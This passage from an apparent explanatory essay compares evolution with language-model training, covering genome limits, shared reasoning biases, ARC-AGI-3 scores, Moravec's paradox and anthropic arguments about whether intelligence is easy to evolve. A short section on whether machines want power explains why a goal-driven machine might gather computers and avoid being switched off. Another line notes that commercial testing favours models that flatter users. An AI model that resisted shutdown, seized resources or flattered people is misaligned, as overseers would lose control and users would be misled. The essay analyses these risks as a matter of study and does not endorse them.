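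| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | Number of surviving offspring | Prediction of human text, then success at tasks and approval from users |
| What varies | Genes, at random | Weights, in a calculated direction |
| What passes to the next generation | A genome of less than 1 gigabyte | As many of the weights as developers want to copy |
| Learning afterwards | Decades of lasting changes to the brain | Mostly within a single conversation or task |
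| Cost of failure | Fewer offspring, or none | A small correction to the weights |

Zador describes animals as the result of two nested processes. Evolution shapes the genome over many generations, and learning shapes one brain during one life. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, so he thinks "supervised evolution" describes it about as accurately as "learning" does.

Karpathy points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not have learned this by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Developers are not going to rerun evolution for a machine, but they can pretrain it on data from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to avoid starting from nothing.

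It is hard to compare how much data people and machines need, because pretraining may stand in for evolution as well as childhood. Meta's Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is 11,000 times the billion words that a person might hear by the age of 20. But the person's total should also include everything they saw and touched and, if pretraining does stand in for evolution, whatever the genome supplies. People clearly need fewer examples than a network that starts from random weights, but nobody knows how to convert our ancestors' lives into tokens, so we can't use the figure of 11,000 to measure how much better the brain's method of learning is.

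### The genome is too small to list the brain's connections

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all, or about three quarters of a gigabyte. Zador puts the number of neurons in the brain at 10¹¹, with about 1,000 connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴ connections. It takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. A complete list would therefore need:

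10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits per connection = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome could hold, even if all of it described the brain. Zador rounds the ratio up to a million. A later paper he co-wrote, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), puts the ratio at between 100,000 and a million for the cortex alone.

Small animals' genomes have room to specify every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so using one bit for each possible connection would take 302 × 302 ≈ 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

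The human genome must contain rules for growing a brain. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rather than clever learning. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. An animal born able to do most of what it needs to do is also more likely to survive long enough to breed.

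But the arithmetic only limits how much detail the genes can specify, so it doesn't show how much of human thought is innate. Someone who believed that people learn nearly everything could use the same calculation to argue that the genome is too small to specify much of human thought.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can pass on a skill. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, while a much smaller network, representing the genome, learned to generate those weights. The smaller network had only about 2,000 parameters, but it produced a digit recogniser that was 94 per cent accurate before any training. A fully trained network reached 98 per cent. When the researchers compressed the weights about 1,000-fold, the untrained recogniser was still 79 per cent accurate. This is good evidence that inherited rules can carry a skill,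 but by Zador's figures the human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring nearly 600 times more than the 1,000-fold compression tested here.

Zador had also suggested that a small genome might be an advantage, because if it has room only for general rules, animals would inherit wiring that helps them learn many different things. The results were mixed. The compressed networks started ahead but then learned no faster than others. A network that had inherited its skill with digits was slightly slower than a blank one at learning to recognise clothes. But in a harder test, a network that inherited compressed versions of its first two layers from one trained on colour photographs learned to read house numbers faster.

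### What a model inherits and what it learns later

Developers can start a new version of a language model from every weight of the old one, with no genome in between. A model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as a human genome. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought this was a problem for Karpathy's comparison between pretraining and evolution. He said that evolution gives people a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself.

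Karpathy replied that pretraining a network to predict text gives it both knowledge and general methods for spotting and continuing patterns. He suspects the knowledge gets in the way, because models rely on it too heavily and struggle with anything unlike what is on the internet. He would like to remove much of it and keep the general methods, which he calls the cognitive core. Patel's objection is still a good one, because a person inherits almost no facts, so a model's knowledge of history or chemistry is weak evidence of how well it could learn them.

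After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but it can still learn from the text in front of it. Patel compared how much storage each kind of learning uses. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the calculation is:

70 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

Text in the current conversation takes up about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much as the weights store per token of training text. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy recollection of something you read a year ago, and the current text to working memory. The difference helps explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in the conversation. But the figures measure storage rather than learning, since a single word can't convey 320 kilobytes of facts.

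A model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends unless someone has saved notes or uses the conversation in later training. People's memories are unreliable, but a person who spends a week learning a job still remembers some of it the following week.

### What failure costs

In a second essay, *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy gives another reason why animals and models differ. An animal can die if it fails to find food, escape predators or deal with rivals, and he thinks this pushes animals towards all-round competence. Nothing happens to a language model when it fails at a simple task, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". Its abilities are therefore jagged, very high in some areas and surprisingly low in others.

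He adds that language models undergo a kind of commercial evolution. Companies test versions on users and keep the ones people use more, which favours models that flatter people.

Karpathy overstates the contrast. Most failures don't kill an animal, and selection can act on very small average differences in reproduction. Selection also doesn't improve skills that never affected reproduction, so human abilities are jagged too, as Chollet's packing puzzles in four dimensions show. The strawberry error is partly a problem of perception, like colour blindness, because models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters.

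The consequences of failure still affect what developers train models to do. Developers improve a model on tasks where they have data or can check the answers, and these tasks overlap only partly with the ones that kept our ancestors alive.

### Errors that people and models share

If models inherit human thought from human text, they should make some of the same mistakes. For example, people tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion. The argument "All roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds right, but it is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted about 90 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

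In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written problems to people and several language models. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Both also tended to do better on the four-card puzzle when its rule was realistic. Arguments that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too, even among arguments of the same type.

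Newer models still make this mistake. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten of them on arguments of every standard form. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave the following shares of correct answers when it had to answer at once:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
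| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model scored 39.1 points higher on valid arguments when belief agreed with logic, and 30.5 points higher on invalid ones, an average gap of 34.8. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the average gap fell to 9.6 points. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained in long chains of reasoning, it fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. Taking time seems to help people too, since Lampinen and colleagues found that those who spent longer on the card puzzle did better.

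Bertolazzi and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid, to get a "validity" direction. They found a "plausibility" direction in the same way from true and false statements. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Pushing a model's activity in the plausibility direction could change its judgments of validity. So these models do mix up validity and plausibility, though nobody has shown that human brains mix them up in the same way.

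Other human biases appear less consistently. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight of them, including anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Depending on the case, between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of answers fitted the bias being tested. *CogBias* (2026) reports that researchers could detect biases from a model's internal activity with 97.8 per cent accuracy, so the biases are not just random errors.

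The biases seem to come mostly from pretraining, when models absorb most of their human text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced 32 biases by giving different models the same later training, and giving the same model different later training. It found that models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their later training.

This is fairly good evidence of inheritance, but a network could also pick up the habit from the facts in its training text, without copying it from human reasoners. Any learner that knows a lot about the world might let that knowledge influence its answer to a logic problem, and in everyday life it is sensible to be more suspicious of an argument with a false conclusion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a model on text from which they had removed human errors of reasoning, and see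 whether the model still made them.

Language models' reasoning also resembles people's only in part. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found belief bias in most of the models it tested, but the models were better at judging whether a conclusion followed than whether it was plausible, while people tend to be better at judging plausibility.

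Machines pick up human habits from training on human data, not from machine learning in general, so a machine that doesn't learn from people needn't inherit those habits. AlphaZero, for example, taught itself Go without any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. But as Karpathy points out, Go is a small, closed world, so this doesn't show that a machine could learn about the real world in the same way.

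### Uneven abilities and the ARC tests

Someone who can do research mathematics can usually work out a simple computer game, but this is less true of language models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, yet scored badly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games.

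The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test of learning new rules. The earlier versions used still pictures. In this one, the player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is:

(actions the person needed ÷ actions the machine needed)²

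The test divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the machine needs, then squares the result to give a score of up to 100 per cent. The person used for comparison is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25 per cent. When the test came out in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The formula made the gap look larger than it was, because a machine that solved every level with ten times as many actions as the person would have scored only 1 per cent.

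The models then improved very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

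The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Faisal (2026) gives the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Machines can also solve most of the still-picture puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. According to OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the researcher Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part of the 2026 contest with a score of 91.25 per cent, using open-source AI and no internet connection. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03 per cent. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. A machine can therefore learn some new rules without first training on trillions of words.

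The two columns in the table differ because of memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while in the other it can also use its earlier reasoning. This change alone raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3 to 100 per cent. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning. Much of the models' apparent inability to learn came from losing their earlier reasoning.

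Researchers have made similar mistakes with animals. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes experiments in which gibbons ignored tools lying on the ground, which made them seem not clever enough to use them, but readily used the tools when they were hung from a branch. We should be careful about inferring what a model can't do from a test designed for human players, who remember the last move without any special settings.

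High scores can also be misleading. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it may have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on a private set of puzzle games, the model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. ARC Prize is working on a fourth test, planned for early 2027, that will require models to invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

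Models solve the games in a partly human way. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of a game as logical statements and made up its own shorthand to track play. Opus 5 translated some tasks into algebra. Few people would play a puzzle game like this, but people invented logic and algebra, and the models learned both from human writing.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers beat the world chess champion long before robots could clear a table. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this kind of contrast to evolution in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that Zador quotes. Seeing and moving have about a billion years of evolution behind them, so people do them extremely well and without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it, and they wrongly assume that the tasks they find hard are hard in themselves.

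Based on this, Zador predicted in 2019 that once artificial networks could match a mouse, human intelligence might be only a small step away, because modern humans appeared very recently and their brains use no fundamentally different machinery from a mouse's. Networks at the time were far from matching a mouse, or even a spider.

Language models now prove open conjectures, though nobody first built a machine with the abilities of a mouse. This supports Moravec's view that abstract reasoning is not as hard as it feels. But it counts against Zador's suggestion that such reasoning has to rest on an animal's skills, and against his claim that only a machine structured like a brain could match people across the range of human abilities. Karpathy's comparison with aeroplanes and birds has held up better, at least for work that a machine can do in text.

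One objection to Moravec's explanation is that an ability's age doesn't predict very well when machines will acquire it. Recognising objects is an ancient ability, but Zador himself listed machine vision among the successes of 2019, several years before machines could do research mathematics. The paradox is also based on a few striking examples. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling a circle from a square, and others are hard for both, such as forecasting the weather two months ahead. These tasks aren't cited as paradoxes, so we can't tell from the famous examples whether there is a general rule.

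The amount of data available may explain more. People have written trillions of words but have made very few recordings of the forces in their hands when they load a dishwasher. Practice is also slow, because a robot has to move in real time and can break things. Evolution may still contribute indirectly, because people do physical tasks without thinking about how they do them, and so can't write down an explanation for a model to learn from.

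Robots have begun to do useful work in factories. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. It failed once in every 25 attempts, even though the parts and surroundings there change little from day to day. A squirrel jumping between branches has to succeed far more often, on branches it has never seen. But if the main obstacle is a shortage of data, robots could catch up quickly once enough of them are working and recording what they do, whereas we would expect much slower progress if the obstacle were Moravec's billion years of evolution.

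### Do machines want power?

Many people want status and control over others, probably because ancestors who had them tended to leave more descendants. LeCun argues that this desire is a separate adaptation, not a result of intelligence. Karpathy likewise lists drives for power and dominance among the traits selection gave animals, and leaves them out of his list for language models. They are right that being good at solving problems doesn't by itself give anyone a particular goal.

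A common argument is that power is useful for almost any goal. A machine given a long calculation, for example, will finish sooner if it gets control of more computers, and won't finish if somebody switches it off. A machine that plans far enough ahead could therefore have a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even without an instinct for dominance. How strong that reason is depends on the machine's exact goal and what else it cares about.

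LeCun's argument therefore removes one reason to expect machines to seek power, but not the other. Language models may also pick up something like human ambition, as they seem to pick up human errors, because the writing they learn from is full of ambitious people.

### Which human features are poor guides to machines?

How hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. The amount of data available and whether a computer can check the answers are better guides, since machines have advanced fastest on tasks with plenty of data and answers a computer can check.

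Inferring one ability from another is also risky with a model. An employer can safely assume that an applicant who has proved a famous conjecture can learn the rules of a simple game, but would have to test a model for that ability separately, and then test it again with different memory settings.

A failure is a weaker guide to a machine's future performance than to a person's. An adult who scores near zero on a reasoning test will probably not reach 80 per cent nine months later, but the best language models did this on ARC-AGI-3 between March and December 2026. The December models were not the same ones as in March. Developers can replace a model in months, whereas human brains have changed little in 40,000 years.

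Human reasoning errors are a better guide, at least for models that learn from human text and answer without working through the problem first. Even then, error rates vary so much that anyone who wants to know whether a particular model makes a particular mistake should test it.

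## Does the evolution of intelligence show that machines can have it?

Long before there were language models, some writers argued that engineers would be able to build intelligent machines because evolution had already produced intelligent animals. In 1976 Hans Moravec compared the situation to the history of flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that something heavier than air could fly long before people built aeroplanes. The philosopher David Chalmers put this argument to feasibility more exactly in 2010. Slightly shortened from the version that Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote, it has two premises:

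1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Hardly any scientist would reject premise 1. Premise 2 is much less obvious. The sun also formed by mechanical, non-miraculous means, but nobody can build one. The usual reason for accepting premise 2 is that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead.

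Foresight helps more with some problems than with others. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. But selection tests small changes in enormous populations over millions of generations, and no team of engineers can run that many trials.

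Computing power may not be enough either. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to one of Moravec's early papers, warns that the ideas of the time might fail even on computers a billion times as powerful. It adds that existing computers might be good enough if somebody knew how to program them.

The argument doesn't specify how engineers will succeed, but Moravec proposed a method. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he pointed out that nearly all intelligent animals are large and mobile, and concluded that building robots that move around was the direct route to human-level machines. Language models learned to do research mathematics without moving, so he was wrong about the method, but this doesn't count against his view that human-level machines were achievable.

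### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of filling in premise 2. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence of how hard it is to find a design for an intelligent mind. A blind process found one, so such designs can't be all that rare, and clever engineers will probably find one too. This requires three assumptions:

- Human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
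- If something is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If something is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The assumption that engineers can achieve what evolution did needs support from evidence other than evolution, such as the record of AI research. But someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need to mention evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are too hard for blind selection.

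The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that creates many slightly different candidates, keeps the ones that do best at some task, varies those, and repeats this many times. If computers become fast enough to repeat all the selection in our ancestors' history, such a program should produce human-level intelligence again, without engineers having to work out how to design it.

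Both versions assume that human intelligence was not hard to evolve, meaning that it would evolve on most other planets with life. The obvious evidence is that it evolved here.

### Why one success may prove nothing

Suppose a million planets have life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, perhaps 900,000 of them end up with intelligent inhabitants. If it is extremely hard to evolve, perhaps only one does. In both cases, any inhabitants who investigate will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes produce observers.

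Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by echoes. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its existence in these animals is evidence that it isn't that hard. We can't draw the same inference from human intelligence, because nobody could discover that they live on a planet where intelligence failed to evolve.

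Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with an extreme hypothesis they call Hard Intelligence, on which human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of such a planet might still argue, as Moravec did, that their own existence shows that intelligence evolves easily.

### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how to reason about selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is heads? You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads now?

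The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Let the reference class be everyone God creates. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Afterwards, heads is much more likely, because it would put everyone in the first ten rooms, whereas tails would put only 10 people out of 1,000 there:

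(½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 10/1,000) = 100/101

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so you should start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

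| Probability of heads | Before you learn your room number | After you learn it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| With self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

In the million-planet example, you might start out thinking that easy and hard evolution are equally likely. If the reference class for self-sampling is all evolved intelligent beings, your own existence doesn't change the odds, because all of those beings live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. On the self-indication assumption, easy evolution becomes 900,000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it creates 900,000 times as many civilisations like ours (assuming civilisations are about the same size). With Hard Intelligence, the factor would be up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

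The self-sampling result also assumes that somebody would exist whichever hypothesis is true. If Hard Intelligence were true in a universe with only a million living planets, there would almost certainly be nobody, so the existence of even one civilisation would be strong evidence against it. Hard Intelligence is a serious possibility only if the universe is extremely large or infinite.

### Which assumption is better?

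The self-indication assumption saves the evolutionary argument, but suspiciously easily. Suppose biologists found evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution. A believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, because the assumption favors easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which far outweighs the evidence's factor of 10²⁴. Self-indication also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many people like them should be certain that they live in one. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the assumption.

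The self-indication assumption fits best with theories on which intelligence is fairly common but slow to evolve, and on which something keeps civilisations from spreading across space, rather than with theories on which intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear on young planets, but ours appeared after 4.5 billion years. Earlier civilisations might also have settled Earth before humans could evolve.

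The self-sampling assumption has its own weakness, which is that its answers depend on the choice of reference class. In the coin toss, if the class includes only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 100/101. Nobody has found a universally accepted rule for choosing the class.

So the mere fact that we evolved is either overwhelming evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve or no evidence at all, depending on an unsolved problem in philosophy. That makes it a poor basis for a forecast about machines. But other facts about the history of life count as evidence even under the self-sampling assumption.

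### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not necessarily anywhere else. If complex learning also evolved in animals that are not our ancestors, that is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. The same reasoning applies to sonar. Suppose you think it equally likely that sonar exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. If you then discover that bats use sonar, you should consider the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

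The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. The human and crow lines separated about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from us about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

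This evidence involves a trade-off between how closely an animal's intelligence resembles ours and how independently it evolved. Elephants are the most like us, but the ancestor we share with them already had a mammal's brain, so their intelligence evolved only partly separately. Octopus intelligence evolved almost from scratch, but it is harder to be sure that it is the same kind of ability. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat everyone at chess but use methods that do not extend to other tasks. An octopus brain might likewise depend on methods that could never lead to human-level thought.

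Birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar brain circuits separately, but partly from types of neuron they both inherited. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared how the brains of chicks, geckos and mice develop. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they see and hear, but the neurons in these circuits form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. The same year, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues reported that birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron (cells that quieten other cells) with mammals and reptiles, while many of their excitatory neurons have diverged.

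Those inherited parts are a problem for the evolutionary argument, because all these animals had an ancestor with neurons, and evolving neurons, or a kind of neuron that works well in large numbers, might have taken extraordinary luck. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Crows and elephants may also share more recent luck with us. If clever birds and mammals could evolve only after an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs, their success isn't independent of ours.

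Crows, elephants and octopuses also don't show how hard the last stage in the evolution of human-level intelligence was, because no other living species has reached that level. Our lack of rivals is only weak evidence that this stage was hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following, by taking over their habitats or killing them. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, call this pulling up the ladder. They mention the debate over whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

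### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the time humans took to evolve is evidence that intelligence is rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Carter assumed that it would stay habitable for a total of about 10 billion years, until the sun runs out of hydrogen in its core. The average time evolution takes to produce intelligence could be anything from millions of years to many trillions, so he saw no reason to expect it to be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter than 10 billion years, we should have appeared when Earth was young. So it is probably much longer, in which case most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

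To explain why intelligence would take so long to evolve, Carter proposed that our evolution included a few hard steps. A hard step is an essential change that would take longer, on average, than the whole time available. He suggested that the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain were hard steps.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the idea with locks. In his example, people have an hour to pick several locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. If there is just one lock, and it normally takes 10 hours to pick, the few who succeed are almost equally likely to open it in any minute of the hour, so they take about 30 minutes on average. The average is also about 30 minutes for a lock that normally takes a million years. So we can't tell from the timing of a hard step how hard it was.

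The timing does say something about how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them within a habitable period of length T, the share that finish by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. Newer estimates give Earth only about another 1.1 billion habitable years, which makes t/T = 4.5/5.6, or about 0.80:

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
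|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | About 3 in 10 billion |

Hanson got nearly the same result, 21 per cent, for seven steps. Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter also raised his original count of one or two.

This modestly supports the evolutionary argument. It rules out a history in which hundreds of lucky accidents led to intelligence, though a single step could still have been almost impossibly unlikely. Hard steps also tend to be far apart. Suppose human intelligence was the last of five and the other four were scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that one of those four fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 4 × 6/4,500, or 0.5 per cent. If most of the hard steps were early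 ones, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can skip them because they already have computers.

But one hard step could lie between apes and people. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how this might have happened. A brain might contain an easy part that selection improves gradually and a hard part that does its job badly. If a far better version of the hard part then appeared by luck, the easy part would be ready to work with it. The steady growth of human brains in the fossil record doesn't rule this out, because skulls show brain size but not how the brain worked.

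### Was Earth simply not ready?

Mills and colleagues question the reasoning that led Carter to propose hard steps. Carter assumed that if intelligence were easy to evolve, nothing would have delayed it. Mills and colleagues suggest that conditions on Earth delayed it. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen, for example, and the early atmosphere had almost none. If intelligence became possible only recently, it may have evolved quite soon after that, with no need for luck.

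They also doubt that events that happened only once must have been improbable. They consider five popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each may have been a rare accident, or the first success may have prevented later ones, for instance by using up the available food or changing the atmosphere. A step may also have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out without leaving a trace.

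The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how this could happen. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of plants took in a photosynthetic bacterium, which became part of its cells. *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago, though scientists long thought that the plant case was the only one. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

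Mills and colleagues have removed much of the reason to infer from our late arrival that intelligence is rare, but they haven't shown that it is common, and they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. A long wait for oxygen also has no bearing on how hard it is to design a mind, since computers don't need oxygen.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the history of life moderately supports the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve once animals had nervous systems. It gives much less support to the view that the earlier steps were not extremely hard, and very little to the same view about the step from apes to people.

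### The cost of rerunning evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much it would take to simulate every neuron that has ever lived, on the grounds that testing an animal's intelligence requires simulating its brain. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has about 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons.

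The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the amount of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second. Models that treat whole groups of neurons together can be 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, so they take between 1 and 10. An electrically realistic model takes about 1.2 million, and the most detailed ones take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many again, or up to about 10¹⁰. Finally, to fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion (10⁹) times faster than life:

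Lowest: 10²⁵ neurons × 1 operation per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ operations per second

Highest: 10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is 1,000 times too low. They may have applied the reduction from simpler models twice.

The mistake makes little difference to their conclusion that nobody would be able to rerun evolution soon. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take about 100 years to reach 10³¹ and about 120 to reach 10³⁴.

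Engineers might be able to reproduce the evolution of intelligence with far less computation than a full simulation would take. Much of natural selection drives things other than intelligence, such as contests between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. An engineer could avoid this waste and give the simulated animals a series of steadily harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't tell which. That uncertainty is too large for their calculation to support or refute the argument.

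If intelligence was hard to evolve, a single rerun of evolution would probably fail to produce it. For example, if intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, engineers would need about a million reruns, and so about a million times as much computation.

### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in an influential 2020 forecast of when AI would match people, often called Bio Anchors. She compared the computing power needed to train such a system with several quantities from biology. One of these, the evolution anchor, was the amount of computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals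 were alive at a time, each performing 10,000 operations per second:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

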